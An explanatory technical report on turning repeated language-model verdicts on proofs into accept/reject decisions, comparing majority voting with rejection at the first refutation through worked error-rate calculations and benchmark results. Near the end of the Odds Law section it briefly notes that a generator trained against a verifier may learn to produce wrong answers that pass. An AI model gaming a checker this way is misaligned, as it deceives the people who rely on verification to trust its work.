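# Verifying model outputs on hard problems: pooling many verdicts or rejecting at the first refutation

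## What is being decided, and by which rules

Output verification means deciding whether something a language model has written (a proof, a program, an answer with its reasoning) is correct. A script can compare a numerical answer with a known one, and a proof checker can confirm that a proof in a formal language such as Lean has no gaps. No such test exists for a proof in ordinary prose, so developers give it to another language model, or another copy of the same one, which reads the problem and the proof and returns a verdict. Because a second run may return a different verdict, developers run the check several times and need a rule for turning conflicting verdicts into one decision.

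### Nine verdicts on one proof

An olympiad problem asks for every function f from the real numbers to the real numbers such that f(x·f(x) + f(y)) = f(x)² + y for all x and y. The answers are f(x) = x and f(x) = −x. A model submits a proof that correctly derives f(x)² = x² for every x, concludes that f(x) must be x everywhere or −x everywhere, and checks that both functions satisfy the equation.

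The conclusion is true, but it does not follow from that step. The equation f(x)² = x² also holds for |x| and for any other function that equals x at some points and −x at others. A complete proof has to use the original equation to rule these functions out. That takes only a couple of lines, but the candidate lacks them, so a grader who gives full marks only to complete arguments would judge it invalid.

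Suppose that a verifier checks the proof nine times, and that seven runs pass it while two report the missing case. If a pass counts as 1 and a refutation as 0, the mean score is 7/9, or about 0.78. The rules in common use give different decisions on these verdicts. Each rule would give the same decision if the proof did cover the case and two runs had overlooked the relevant lines.

| Rule | Decision | If the proof is invalid | If the proof is valid |
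|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict, drawn at random | accept, with probability 7/9 | wrong 7 times in 9 | wrong 2 times in 9 |
| Majority vote | accept | false accept | correct |
| Mean score, cutoff 0.5 | accept | false accept | correct |
| Mean score, cutoff 0.8 | reject | correct | false reject |
| First refutation | reject | correct | false reject |

A rule based only on verdict counts cannot distinguish a correct output from an incorrect one with the same counts. Choosing a rule means choosing whether to risk accepting incorrect outputs or rejecting correct ones more often.

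### What a verifier is, and why its verdicts differ

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) assigns each problem a set of valid solutions, and a candidate either belongs to that set or does not. The paper defines a verifier as anything that takes a problem and a candidate and returns pass or reject. Many verifiers also give reasons, and some return a score instead of pass or reject.

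Which solutions count as valid depends on the grading convention. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, counted an olympiad proof as correct only if human graders had given it all 7 points. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, also accepted 6 points on one of their datasets. The proof with the missing case could count as correct under one convention and incorrect under the other.

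Verdicts differ because a language model writes its text one token at a time and draws each token from a probability distribution. A parameter called temperature controls how random the draws are. At a very low temperature, repeated runs would produce nearly the same output, so Huang and colleagues set it to 1.0 to get more diverse results. One run may check the algebra that leads to f(x)² = x² but not the step after it, while another run flags that step.

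*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) contains a mild case of this. A candidate solution simplified −1 + 3(x − 8)/2 to (3/2)x − 23/2, where the constant should be −13. The verifier wrote several checks of the solution and gave an average probability of 0.438 that the answer was correct. At least one check found the error, but an average so near 0.5 suggests that others did not.

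A rule that combines verdicts makes a *false accept* when it accepts an invalid candidate and a *false reject* when it rejects a valid one. Its *catch rate* is the share of invalid candidates it rejects. Papers that treat valid candidates as the positive class call the catch rate the true negative rate and the false-reject rate the false negative rate.

How serious each mistake is depends on what happens after the decision. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, describe a system of Nemotron models that generates, checks and revises proofs in rounds, and that reached the gold-medal threshold at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. A false accept ends that system's search on a bad proof, whereas a false reject only causes a delay, because the rejected proof stays in the pool and can return in revised form. Nie and colleagues consider open research problems,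 where human experts read whatever the verifier passes. A false reject may then lose a discovery for good, while a false accept takes up some of an expert's reading time. The first team is therefore stricter about accepting proofs and the second about rejecting them, and both choices are reasonable.

### The r-of-n family

Most of the rules in the table collect n verdicts and reject the candidate if at least r are refutations. With n = 9, the first-refutation rule is r = 1 and the majority vote is r = 5. The r = 9 rule, which Nie and colleagues call the optimistic rule, rejects only when every verdict is a refutation. The proof above received two refutations, so it fails at r = 1 and r = 2 and passes at every higher setting.

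A cutoff on the mean score also belongs to the family if each verdict is either pass or reject, because the mean is then the share of passes. With nine verdicts, a cutoff of 0.8 is the rule r = 2. The mean is a different kind of rule only when verdicts are graded. For example, the verifier of Moshkov and colleagues gives 1 to a complete proof, 0.5 to one with minor errors and 0 to one with fatal errors. Two proofs with the same number of full scores can then have different means.

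Some papers count passes, while others count refutations. Moshkov and colleagues write 14/16 for a rule that accepts a proof when at least 14 of 16 judgments give full score. If a rule requires k passes out of n judgments, then r = n − k + 1 refutations are enough to reject a proof. Under 14/16, three judgments below full score are enough. Their competition system used 16/16, so a single judgment below full score rejected the proof (r = 1).

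If every verdict is either a pass or a refutation, "accept only if all verdicts pass" and "reject if any verdict refutes" are the same rule, because "not all pass" means the same as "at least one refutes."

The two methods can differ in when the checking stops. Collecting every verdict takes n runs per candidate. If the checks run in sequence, they can stop as soon as later verdicts can't change the result. This works for any value of r. For example, a majority vote of nine can stop at the fifth verdict of either kind. At r = 1, checking can stop at the first refutation, so only rejected candidates can take fewer than n runs. An accepted candidate must pass all n.

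Real systems depart from this in small ways. In the single-model version that Moshkov and colleagues used for comparison, each proof could receive up to 64 checks, and checking stopped after eight verdicts below full score. The first of those eight was enough to reject the proof, but the other seven were still useful because the system ranks rejected proofs by score and revises the best of them. Some checks also end without a readable verdict. In those cases the two descriptions are not equivalent, because such a check is neither a pass nor a refutation. The competition system could not accept a proof with an incomplete panel, even if no verdict had counted against it.

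### Why one refutation might be enough

The case for r = 1 starts from an asymmetry in checking proofs. According to *Proof Verification Is Obligation Coverage*, one fatal obstruction actually present in the text is enough to reject a proof, while accepting it requires that every precondition, case split and dependency hold. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark on this strict view, with human experts grading model-written solutions step by step. A step that rests on an earlier mistake counts as wrong, and one wrong step makes the whole solution wrong. Under this grading, Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout.

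The same asymmetry applies to verdicts. A pass usually means that one run found no error, which is weak evidence if the flaw is easy to miss. A refutation comes with a location and a reason. In the example, a majority vote lets seven runs that may never have questioned the decisive step outvote two that did. The nine runs are closer to nine searches of the same text, two of which found something, than to nine opinions on one question. Huang and colleagues argue along these lines for the first-refutation rule, which they call "pessimistic verification" and which rejects a proof as soon as any run finds an error.

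All of this assumes that the reported error exists. A verifier can misread the problem, flag a justification as missing when the proof gives it two lines later, or mark a correct lemma as false. Under the first-refutation rule, one such mistake is enough to reject a valid proof, and each additional run is another chance to make one.

How often this happens varies greatly with the verifier. Huang and colleagues read proofs that human graders had marked correct but verifiers had rejected. For the small model Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 such rejections were based on nonsense, compared with 2 of 20 for GPT-5. Of GPT-5's other 18 rejections, half pointed to minor slips and half to critical errors that, in the reviewers' judgment, the graders had missed. So a refutation that contradicts the official label may point to an imaginary error, a real but minor slip, or a critical error that makes the proof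 invalid. Whether a minor slip also invalidates the proof depends on the grading convention.

### Three senses of "hard"

Papers on this subject speak of hard problems and mean at least three different things, which affect the rules differently.

A problem can be hard in the sense that errors in its solutions are difficult to spot, as in *Hard2Verify*, whose solutions come from strong models and contain the mistakes such models naturally make. Pandit and colleagues found that weaker verifiers did badly there because they marked nearly every step as correct. In this report's terms, their *detection rate*, the chance that a single verdict refutes an invalid candidate, was low.

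Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describes a number theory manuscript in which twelve rounds of review with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error. OSVerify, a system that first proposes specific errors and then checks each one, found an error while running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a single case, and Liu helped to develop OSVerify, but it shows that repeated review with strong models does not guarantee that an error will be found.

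A problem may also be hard in that the verifier could not have solved it. Nie and colleagues deliberately reproduced this situation by using relatively weak models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-5-mini, to check competition and research mathematics. Such a verifier may overlook errors. It may plausibly also take a correct but unfamiliar argument for a mistake, which would raise its *false-alarm rate*, the chance that a single verdict refutes a valid candidate. Still, a verifier can sometimes check a problem it cannot solve. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) notes that some tasks are hard to solve but easy to verify, and others the reverse.

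Finally, valid candidates may be rare. An accepted proof is then more likely to be wrong, even if the verifier judges each proof just as well. Mahdavi and colleagues asked GPT-5 to judge 48 proofs of two difficult olympiad problems, all of which contained critical errors. GPT-5 rejected 41 of them, an accuracy of about 85%, but all seven proofs it accepted were wrong. A rule that rejected every proof would have scored 100% on the same set and been useless. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor measure of a verifier when valid candidates are rare.

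### Deciding on one candidate, choosing among several

The rules described so far accept or reject a single candidate. Mahdavi and colleagues call this verification, and distinguish it from selection, which picks the best of several candidates. Selection always returns a candidate, even if all of them are invalid, whereas verification can reject them all.

A rule that works well for one task may work badly for the other. Suppose ten proofs have each drawn at least one refutation in sixteen runs. The first-refutation rule rejects all ten and can't rank them, but a mean score still places a proof with one refutation above one with fifteen. Moshkov and colleagues used both rules. During the search, their system accepted a proof only if it received 16 full scores out of 16. It then ranked up to three finalists by the mean of 48 new scores. A system can also select a proof without scoring each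 one separately, by running a tournament in which a model compares two proofs at a time.

The term "pessimistic verification" is used for both tasks. In *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) use it for a selection method by Shi and Jin, which groups sampled solutions by final answer, averages the verifier's scores within each group and penalizes groups with few members. The term also refers to rejecting a proof at the first refutation, which has little else in common with Shi and Jin's method.

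### From voting on answers to repeated checks

Selection came first. In 2022 Wang and colleagues proposed self-consistency, which samples many solutions to a problem and returns the most frequent final answer. It needs no verifier, but a program must be able to match and count the answers, which rules out proofs. It also goes wrong when most of the samples share a mistake. *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier* (2022) raised that objection and weighted each vote by a trained verifier's estimate of the probability that the solution was correct. The verifier was a classifier and gave no explanation.

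*Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) combined the two kinds of rule that later work would treat as alternatives. Its method sampled several checks of each reasoning step, took a majority vote, and kept a solution only if every step passed.

Later verifiers reasoned in text before giving a verdict. Zhang and colleagues trained one in 2024 and compared it with a scoring classifier on a school math problem about two streaming services that cost $10 each. The candidate solution had charged $10 for both together. The classifier gave it a score of 0.999. The text-writing verifier calculated the correct price of the bundle, found the discrepancy and gave the solution 0.0015. Such a verifier can reason differently on each run, so sampling it repeatedly became worthwhile. Zhang and colleagues averaged 32 runs by default.

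By late 2025, it had become routine to check olympiad proofs repeatedly. Huang and colleagues report that DeepSeekMath-V2, a model trained both to write and to check proofs, ran 64 independent checks on each of its many candidate proofs. They observed that such systems generally gave special weight to negative verdicts, although nobody had rigorously tested this as a verification method in its own right.

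## How to calculate the errors each rule makes

If verdicts are independent, the detection rate d on invalid candidates and the false-alarm rate f on valid ones determine how often each rule errs. Independence means that, once we know whether a candidate is valid, the result of one run doesn't help predict the next. The calculations also assume that d is the same for every invalid candidate and f is the same for every valid one. Real verdicts violate both assumptions, since some errors are harder to find than others and repeated runs of a model tend to miss the same ones. The results below are therefore a baseline, and actual error rates may differ.

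The running example uses n = 9 verdicts from a weak verifier with d = 0.3 and f = 0.1. The verifier misses the flaw in seven out of ten readings of a bad proof and reports a fatal error in one out of ten readings of a good one.

### The first-refutation rule

An invalid candidate gets past the first-refutation rule only if every run misses the error. Each run misses it with probability 1 − d, so all n miss it with probability (1 − d)ⁿ. The same reasoning applies to a valid candidate, which survives only if no run raises a false alarm:

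- catch rate = 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ
- false-reject rate = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

In the example, 0.7⁹ is about 0.04 and 0.9⁹ is about 0.39. The rule therefore rejects 96% of invalid candidates, up from 30% for a single verdict, but also 61% of valid ones, up from 10%.

Both rates rise with n. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), whose method accepts a proof only if every run accepts it, explains that another run can add a reported error but can never remove one. This holds even if the runs aren't independent. The formulas also show how fast each rate rises. Once the rule catches nearly every wrong candidate, further runs mostly reject valid ones. Going from 9 runs to 20, for example, would raise the catch rate by only four points, to 99.9%, but would raise the false-reject rate from 61% to 88%.

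Huang and colleagues defend the rule partly by arguing that mistaken refutations are rare. How rare they need to be depends on n. When f is small, the false-reject rate is roughly n times f, so f has to be well below 1/n. Even with a false-alarm rate of 2%, the rule rejects 17% of valid candidates over nine checks and 73% over 64.

### Requiring more than one refutation

For other values of r, the calculation needs the chance of getting exactly k refutations in n verdicts. For an invalid candidate this is the binomial probability C(n, k) · dᵏ · (1 − d)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n runs refute. The rule "reject if at least r of n verdicts refute" then has

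- catch rate = the sum of C(n, k) · dᵏ · (1 − d)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over k = r, r + 1, …, n
- false-reject rate = the same sum with f in place of d

For small r, it is quicker to calculate the probability that a candidate is accepted and subtract it from 1. With r = 2, an invalid candidate is accepted if it receives no refutations (probability 0.040) or exactly one (9 × 0.3 × 0.7⁸, or 0.156), so the catch rate is about 0.80. For a valid candidate, these two probabilities are both 0.387, so the false-reject rate is 0.23.

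How far to trust an accepted candidate also depends on p, the share of all candidates that are valid. Among accepted candidates, the valid share is

p · (1 − false-reject rate) / [p · (1 − false-reject rate) + (1 − p) · (1 − catch rate)].

The table applies this to 1,000 candidates of which 100 are valid.

| Rule | Catch rate | False-reject rate | Valid accepted | Invalid accepted | Valid share of accepted |
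|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single verdict | 0.30 | 0.10 | 90 | 630 | 12.5% |
| First refutation (r = 1) | 0.96 | 0.61 | 39 | 36 | 52% |
| Two of nine | 0.80 | 0.23 | 77 | 176 | 31% |
| Three of nine | 0.54 | 0.05 | 95 | 417 | 19% |
| Four of nine | 0.27 | 0.008 | 99 | 657 | 13% |
| Majority (r = 5) | 0.10 | 0.001 | 100 | 811 | 11% |

Nie and colleagues express the last column as a workload, the number of accepted candidates that an expert must read for each valid one found. This is the reciprocal of the valid share. Without any filtering, an expert would read ten proofs per valid one. Majority voting reduces that to 9.1, so collecting nine verdicts saves almost no reading. The two-of-nine rule reduces it to 3.3 and first refutation (r = 1) to 1.9, but under first refutation the expert never sees 61 of the 100 valid proofs.

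### When a majority vote gets better with more verdicts

The usual argument for majority voting is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If each voter independently has a chance above one half of being right, the majority's chance of being right rises towards 1 as voters are added, but it falls towards 0 if each voter's chance is below one half. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) gives a bound on how quickly the error shrinks in the first case. With n independent voters who are each right with probability q above one half, the majority errs with probability at most exp(−2n(q − ½)²).

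A verdict is right with probability d on invalid candidates and 1 − f on valid ones. More votes therefore improve detection only if d is above one half, and they reduce false rejects only if f is below one half. The example verifier meets only the second condition. Its majority catches 30% of invalid candidates with one vote, 22% with three, 16% with five and 10% with nine, while the false-reject rate falls from 10% with one vote to 0.1% with nine. As more votes are added, the majority approaches a rule that accepts every candidate.

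An overall accuracy figure can hide this. On a benchmark where half of the candidates are valid, the example verifier is right 60% of the time (the average of 30% and 90%). The majority of nine verdicts is right only 55% of the time, and its accuracy falls towards 50% as votes are added, although Condorcet's theorem applied to the 60% figure would predict that voting helps.

The problem is the position of the cutoff. As n grows, the share of refutations settles near d for invalid candidates and near f for valid ones, so any cutoff between f and d eventually separates the two groups. Majority voting puts the cutoff at one half, which is outside the range from 0.1 to 0.3. With 64 verdicts and a cutoff of 12 or more refutations (just under 19%), the same weak verifier would catch 98.5% of invalid candidates and wrongly reject 2.4% of valid ones. On those 64 verdicts, a majority vote would catch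 fewer than 1 in 500 invalid candidates, and rejecting at the first refutation would reject 99.9% of valid ones.

Those numbers are very good for a poor verifier, but they depend entirely on the verdicts being independent. Some evidence suggests that real verdicts aren't. On an olympiad benchmark, Huang and colleagues found that a single check by GPT-5-mini passed 92% of valid proofs, and their combined score for the model implies that it caught about two thirds of invalid ones. If verdicts were independent at those rates, a majority of nine would catch about 85% of invalid proofs, but majority voting made almost no difference when they compared the rules on that benchmark.

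### How much one refutation is worth

So far we have described each rule only by its two error rates. We can also calculate how likely a particular candidate is to be invalid given its verdicts, and odds are convenient for this. If 10% of candidates are valid, the odds that a candidate is invalid are 9 to 1 before any check.

By Bayes' rule, each verdict multiplies these odds by the ratio of its probabilities under the two hypotheses. A refutation has probability d if the candidate is invalid and f if it is valid, so it multiplies the odds of invalidity by d/f. A pass multiplies them by (1 − d)/(1 − f). For the example verifier, these factors are 3 and 0.78. A refutation is stronger evidence than a pass, but four or five passes are enough to cancel it.

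With k refutations among n independent verdicts, the combined factor is

(d/f)ᵏ · ((1 − d)/(1 − f))ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

For one refutation and eight passes, this is 3 × 0.78⁸, or about 0.40. The result is below 1, so one refutation from a panel of nine is evidence *for* the candidate. An invalid candidate would draw 2.7 refutations on average and a valid one 0.9, so a single refutation is more likely if the candidate is valid.

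The conclusion changes if false alarms are rarer. The next table keeps d at 0.3 and varies f.

| Refutations among nine | f = 0.1 | f = 0.02 | f = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.02 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 21 | 307 |

*Factor by which the verdicts multiply the odds that the candidate is invalid.*

At f = 0.02, one refutation and eight passes have almost no net effect on the candidate's chance of being valid. At f = 0.005, the same nine verdicts make the candidate less likely to be valid. If one candidate in ten is valid initially, the chance that a candidate with one refutation in nine is valid is 22% at the largest of the three values of f, 10% at f = 0.02 and 3% at f = 0.005.

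The olympiad proof with the missing case received two refutations in nine verdicts. If half of all such proofs are valid, these verdicts raise the probability that the proof is invalid from 50% to only 61% with the f = 0.1 verifier, but to 96% with f = 0.02. Someone who sees "seven passes, two refutations" and doesn't know the verifier's false-alarm rate can't tell which case applies. The detection rate also matters, but f matters more here because it is the denominator of d/f, and a small change in f near zero changes that ratio a lot.

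### A test whose refutations are never wrong

The ratio d/f becomes infinite when f is zero, as it is for a well-known test in number theory. *Probabilistic Algorithm for Testing Primality* (Rabin, 1980), which builds on earlier work by Gary Miller, describes a test for whether a large number N is prime or composite. The algorithm picks a random whole number b between 1 and N and looks for either of two signs that N is composite.

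One sign comes from Fermat's little theorem. If N is prime, dividing b^(N−1) by N leaves remainder 1, so any other remainder proves that N is composite. For the other sign, the algorithm repeatedly halves the exponent N − 1 until it is odd. After each halving, it subtracts 1 from the resulting power of b and checks whether the result shares a factor with N that is greater than 1 and smaller than N. A prime has no such factor. Rabin calls a number b that produces either sign a *witness* to the compositeness of N.

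For example, N = 91 is composite, since it equals 7 × 13. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves remainder 64, so b = 2 is a witness. But b = 9 is not a witness. Since 9³ = 729 = 8 × 91 + 1, both 9⁴⁵ and 9⁹⁰ leave remainder 1, as they would if 91 were prime. A number that passes the test for one base may therefore still be composite, whereas a single witness proves that it is.

Rabin proved that for every composite number above 4, at least three quarters of the choices of b are witnesses. Here, d is at least 0.75 and f is 0. The first-refutation rule therefore has a false-reject rate of zero for any n and a false-accept rate of at most 1/4ⁿ, which is less than 0.0004% for nine choices of b. A majority vote over the same nine results would also work reasonably well, because d is above one half, but in the worst case it would declare 4.9% of composite numbers prime, despite up to four results proving the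 number composite.

Rabin's bound of three quarters holds for each composite number separately, so the test does not do badly on any composite, and the random choice of b makes the runs independent. Unlike Rabin's test, language-model verifiers raise false alarms, and nobody has a comparable guarantee that a verifier will find any given error in a proof.

Rabin also warned against taking an error bound of 1/4ⁿ to mean that a number which passes is prime with probability 1 − 1/4ⁿ. The bound limits how often the procedure errs when N is composite. The same distinction applies to proof checking. The first-refutation rule in the running example has a false-accept rate of only 4%, yet 48% of the candidates it accepts are invalid, because invalid candidates were nine times as common as valid ones to start with.

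### Why counting refutations is the right kind of rule

Nine pass-or-refute verdicts can come in 2⁹ = 512 different sequences, and a rule could reject any set of them. For instance, it could use only the first verdict, or reject only if two refutations come in a row. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a basic theorem of statistics, identifies the rule with the highest catch rate for a given limit on the false-reject rate. That rule rejects the sequences with the highest likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the sequence if the candidate is invalid divided by its probability if the candidate is valid.

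Stanford University's lecture notes *Simple alternatives and the Neyman-Pearson lemma* (2016) give the intuition. Adding a sequence to the rejection list raises both the catch rate and the false-reject rate. The sensible order is to start with the sequences that add the most to the catch rate per unit of false rejects, and to stop when the false-reject rate reaches its allowed limit.

For independent verdicts from one verifier, the likelihood ratio is the factor from the previous calculation, (d/f)ᵏ · ((1 − d)/(1 − f))ⁿ⁻ᵏ. It depends on the sequence only through the number of refutations k, and it rises with k as long as d is greater than f. The best list therefore starts with the sequence of nine refutations, continues with those of eight, and so on down to some cutoff, which makes it a threshold rule. Using only the first verdict catches 30% of invalid candidates and rejects 10% of valid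 ones, while the three-of-nine rule catches 54% and rejects 5%.

The argument covers both first refutation and majority voting, since each is a threshold rule. Each is optimal for some limit on false rejects, but neither is optimal in general. The argument relies on verdicts carrying no information beyond pass or refute. If the verdicts come from different models, or include scores or reasons, a plain count discards information.

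For research mathematics, Nie and colleagues adopt the Neyman-Pearson objective, which is to maximize the catch rate while keeping the false-reject rate below a set limit. Choosing r this way requires only an estimate of f, which a developer can get by running the verifier on proofs already known to be correct. Suppose the limit is 10% and n = 9. The smallest permitted threshold is r = 3 at f = 0.1, r = 2 at f = 0.02, and r = 1 at f = 0.005. If d is 0.3 throughout, the corresponding catch rates are 54%, 80% and 96%. The detection rate d affects the catch rate but not which threshold is best under the limit.

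Because r is a whole number, the rule often leaves part of the allowance unused. At f = 0.1, the three-of-nine rule has a false-reject rate of 5.3%, and the two-of-nine rule has one of 23%. In theory, a developer could use the whole 10% by also rejecting a random 27% of candidates with exactly two refutations, which would raise the catch rate from 54% to 61%. According to Stanford University's notes, though, probably no one would want a statistical conclusion that depends on a coin flip.

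Nie and colleagues stress that all such threshold tuning only moves the verifier along its trade-off curve, without changing the curve itself. Catching more invalid candidates at the same false-reject rate requires more information, either from further independent verdicts or from a verifier that better separates valid from invalid candidates.

### How prior odds and costs fix the threshold

A limit on false rejects is one way to choose r. Another is to put a price on each mistake. Let A be the cost of accepting an invalid candidate and R the cost of rejecting a valid one. Rejecting is the cheaper choice when R times the probability of validity is less than A times the probability of invalidity. Rearranged, this says to reject when

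likelihood ratio > (R/A) · p/(1 − p),

where p is again the share of candidates that are valid. The notes in Simon Fraser University's *Hypothesis Testing* prove the general result, that a cutoff on the likelihood ratio minimizes any weighted sum of the two error rates. Here the weights are the costs multiplied by how common each kind of candidate is.

For the example verifier, the likelihood ratios are 0.10, 0.40, 1.5, 6.0 and 23 for zero to four refutations. The threshold is the smallest number of refutations whose ratio exceeds the cutoff.

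| Valid share p | Cost of a false reject relative to a false accept | Cutoff | Best r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | equal | 0.11 | 1 |
| 50% | equal | 1 | 2 |
| 10% | 20 times | 2.2 | 3 |
| 10% | 100 times | 11 | 4 |
| 5% | equal | 0.05 | reject everything |

The first row is consistent with the earlier finding that one refutation in nine is evidence for the candidate. The verdicts raise the chance of validity from 10% to only 22%, so rejecting the candidate is still the better choice if accepting an invalid candidate is as bad as rejecting a valid one. If half of all candidates are valid, the same verdicts leave the candidate with a 71% chance, and rejecting it would be a mistake. Rejecting at the first refutation can therefore be the right policy even with a verifier that raises many false alarms, provided that valid candidates are rare and losing one isn't especially harmful.

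In the last row, a candidate that passes all nine checks is still more likely invalid than valid, so no threshold on nine verdicts can justify accepting it. The developer would need at least twelve checks, all of them passes.

In some systems, rejecting a candidate causes about the same loss whether or not it was valid, for instance because the system must then generate another. Aksu treats this case with Chow's rule, which accepts only if the probability of validity exceeds 1 minus the ratio of the loss from rejecting to the loss from a wrong acceptance. If the loss from a wrong acceptance is ten times the loss from rejecting, the candidate needs a probability above 90%. If its probability starts at 10%, the example verifier would have to check it 18 times without refuting it.

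### The threshold in Odds Law

Aksu's main theorem compares two ways of making unreliable components reliable and gives a critical value for each. Majority voting works only if each voter is right more than half the time. Verification, where the system keeps a candidate only if it passes every check, has a much weaker requirement. Each pass multiplies the odds that the candidate is correct by Λ, the verifier's pass rate on correct candidates divided by its pass rate on incorrect ones. As long as Λ is above 1, enough passes bring the reliability of accepted candidates as close to 100% as desired, but no number of passes helps if Λ equals 1.

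In the notation used here, Λ is (1 − f)/(1 − d), so the condition Λ > 1 means only that d is greater than f. The example verifier meets this condition, with Λ = 1.29, although its detection rate is far too low for a majority vote. The clearest theoretical argument for first refutation is that a verifier can be wrong about most invalid candidates and still make the accepted ones trustworthy.

But the theorem covers only the candidates that the system accepts, so it doesn't count the valid ones that the system rejects. Raising the running example from 10% to 99% reliability takes 28 passes in a row, and only 5% of valid candidates would survive that many checks. Aksu assumes that the system generates a fresh candidate after each rejection, so rejecting valid candidates only adds computation. In this example, the system would go through about 190 candidates, on average, for each one it accepted.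 Generating new candidates is possible for a model that can keep writing proofs, but a referee has only one manuscript, and a 95% chance of rejecting a valid proof would make the check useless.

The paper compares the two methods using a solver that is right 55% of the time and a verifier that passes 80% of correct answers and 20% of incorrect ones. Requiring five passes in a row makes accepted answers 99.9% reliable and takes a few dozen model calls, while voting needs about 1,400 samples to reach the same level. But those votes are the solver's answers, not a verifier's verdicts, so the comparison is little help in deciding how to combine verdicts. A majority vote on this verifier's verdicts would also work. Taking the majority of five would make accepted answers 95% reliable and reject 6% of correct ones, whereas requiring five passes rejects 67% of them.

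The theorem requires fresh candidates, checks that err independently, and a verifier whose quality stays fixed. Aksu calls the independence assumption idealized and leaves partly correlated checks as an open problem. The verifier's quality can fall if developers train the generator to get past it. The generator may then learn to write wrong answers that the verifier passes as often as correct ones, at which point Λ is 1 and further checks add no information.

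The numerical support for these laws comes from a simulation in a companion paper, *Maestro Order* (Aksu, 2026), which reports a close match. The simulated solver and verifier are random draws with preset error rates, so the result confirms the algebra but doesn't show how closely the verdicts of actual language models follow it.

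## Rejecting a candidate at the first refutation

The formulas for the first-refutation rule take the detection rate and the false-alarm rate as given, but measuring these rates requires experiments with actual models. Huang and colleagues tested the rule on three collections of proofs. They expected false alarms to be rare because current models usually reason soundly before they point to an error.

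### Three forms of the rule

The simplest form runs the same check of the whole proof n times in parallel. The verifier must check that the proof reaches the required conclusion, that each calculation is right, that the theorems apply where the proof uses them, and that the proof adds no assumptions. It is also told to pass a proof whose only faults are minor and easy to fix.

The *vertical* form splits the proof into chunks of at most k lines and checks each chunk once. The verifier still receives the problem and the complete proof, but it looks for errors only in its chunk. In the olympiad proof with the missing case, one chunk would contain the step from f(x)² = x² to the conclusion that f(x) is x everywhere or −x everywhere. A verifier checking only those few lines should be more likely to flag the step, and it can still use the rest of the proof to see whether the missing argument comes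 later. The disadvantage is that every chunk gets the same close check, which uses unnecessary compute when the proof contains an error so obvious that one quick check would have found it.

The *progressive* form deals with obvious errors first. It checks the whole proof once, then each half, then each quarter, and so on. After every round it drops any proof that a check has refuted, so only the remaining proofs are checked more closely. Each round has twice as many checks as the one before, so n rounds need at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1 checks per proof. A second setting, k, limits how small the pieces can get.

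For most of their comparisons, Huang and colleagues used three rounds and pieces of at least six lines. With these settings, a 24-line proof gets seven checks, with one covering the whole proof, two covering twelve lines each and four covering six lines each. The settings are also the defaults in THUNLP-MT's *pverify*, the code the team released with the paper.

All three forms reject at r = 1, but the formulas for identical runs apply only to the repeated form. In the other two, a check of one piece is unlikely to find a flaw in another, but a false alarm about any piece is still enough to reject the proof.

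### Results on three benchmarks

IMO-GradingBench contains 1,000 solutions to olympiad-level problems, each with a human score out of 7. The team used 300 of them for most experiments, after confirming that GPT-5-mini scored about the same on the subset as on the full set. *Hard2Verify* supplied 200 more solutions with human labels.

The team built the third benchmark, QiuZhen-Bench, from 1,054 problems used in a Chinese university mathematics contest and Tsinghua University's doctoral qualifying exams. Language models wrote the proofs and GPT-5 labelled them, so a verifier's score measures its agreement with GPT-5 rather than with mathematicians. In an example command from THUNLP-MT for this benchmark, GPT-5 judges GPT-5-mini's proofs using the progressive form. Labels produced that way would already reflect the rule the benchmark is meant to test.

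The main measure was balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the share of valid proofs that pass and the catch rate. It gives both rates equal weight, and a rule that accepts everything or rejects everything scores zero.

Majority voting made almost no difference on the 300 olympiad solutions, whereas the first-refutation rule improved steadily as n grew. The team left majority voting out of its later experiments, so this direct comparison covers only one benchmark. It also doesn't include any thresholds between r = 1 and a majority.

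The next table gives GPT-5-mini's results on the same 300 solutions. The catch rate for the single check follows from the other two figures in its column.

| | One check of the whole proof | Progressive form, up to seven checks |
|---|---|---|
| Valid proofs passed | 0.923 | 0.857 |
| Catch rate | about 0.675 | 0.842 |
| Balanced F1 | 0.780 | 0.849 |

The false-accept rate fell from about 32% to 16%, while the false-reject rate rose from 8% to 14%. In a batch of 1,000 candidate proofs, 100 of them valid, this change would mean accepting about 150 fewer invalid proofs but rejecting about seven more valid ones. Most users would accept that trade unless rejecting a valid proof had serious consequences.

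The repeated form did about as well as the progressive form. In a supplementary comparison, GPT-5-mini reached a balanced F1 of 0.87 with twelve checks of the whole proof and 0.85 with the progressive form, which used about a fifth of the tokens. Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 0.77 with the repeated form and 0.79 with the progressive form, both far above the 0.52 of a single check. Differences of 0.02 could easily be chance on a few hundred proofs. In these figures, the main advantage of the progressive form is that it uses fewer tokens.

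Twelve repeated checks also rejected far fewer valid proofs than they would have if the verdicts were independent. GPT-5-mini refuted 7.7% of valid proofs in a single check, so twelve independent checks would reject 62% of them. But a balanced F1 of 0.87 is impossible if the rule rejects more than 23% of valid proofs, even if it catches every invalid one. The verifier must therefore have repeatedly refuted the same supposedly valid proofs. Some of these proofs may confuse the model. Others may contain real errors that the human graders missed, so the verifier was right to refute them.

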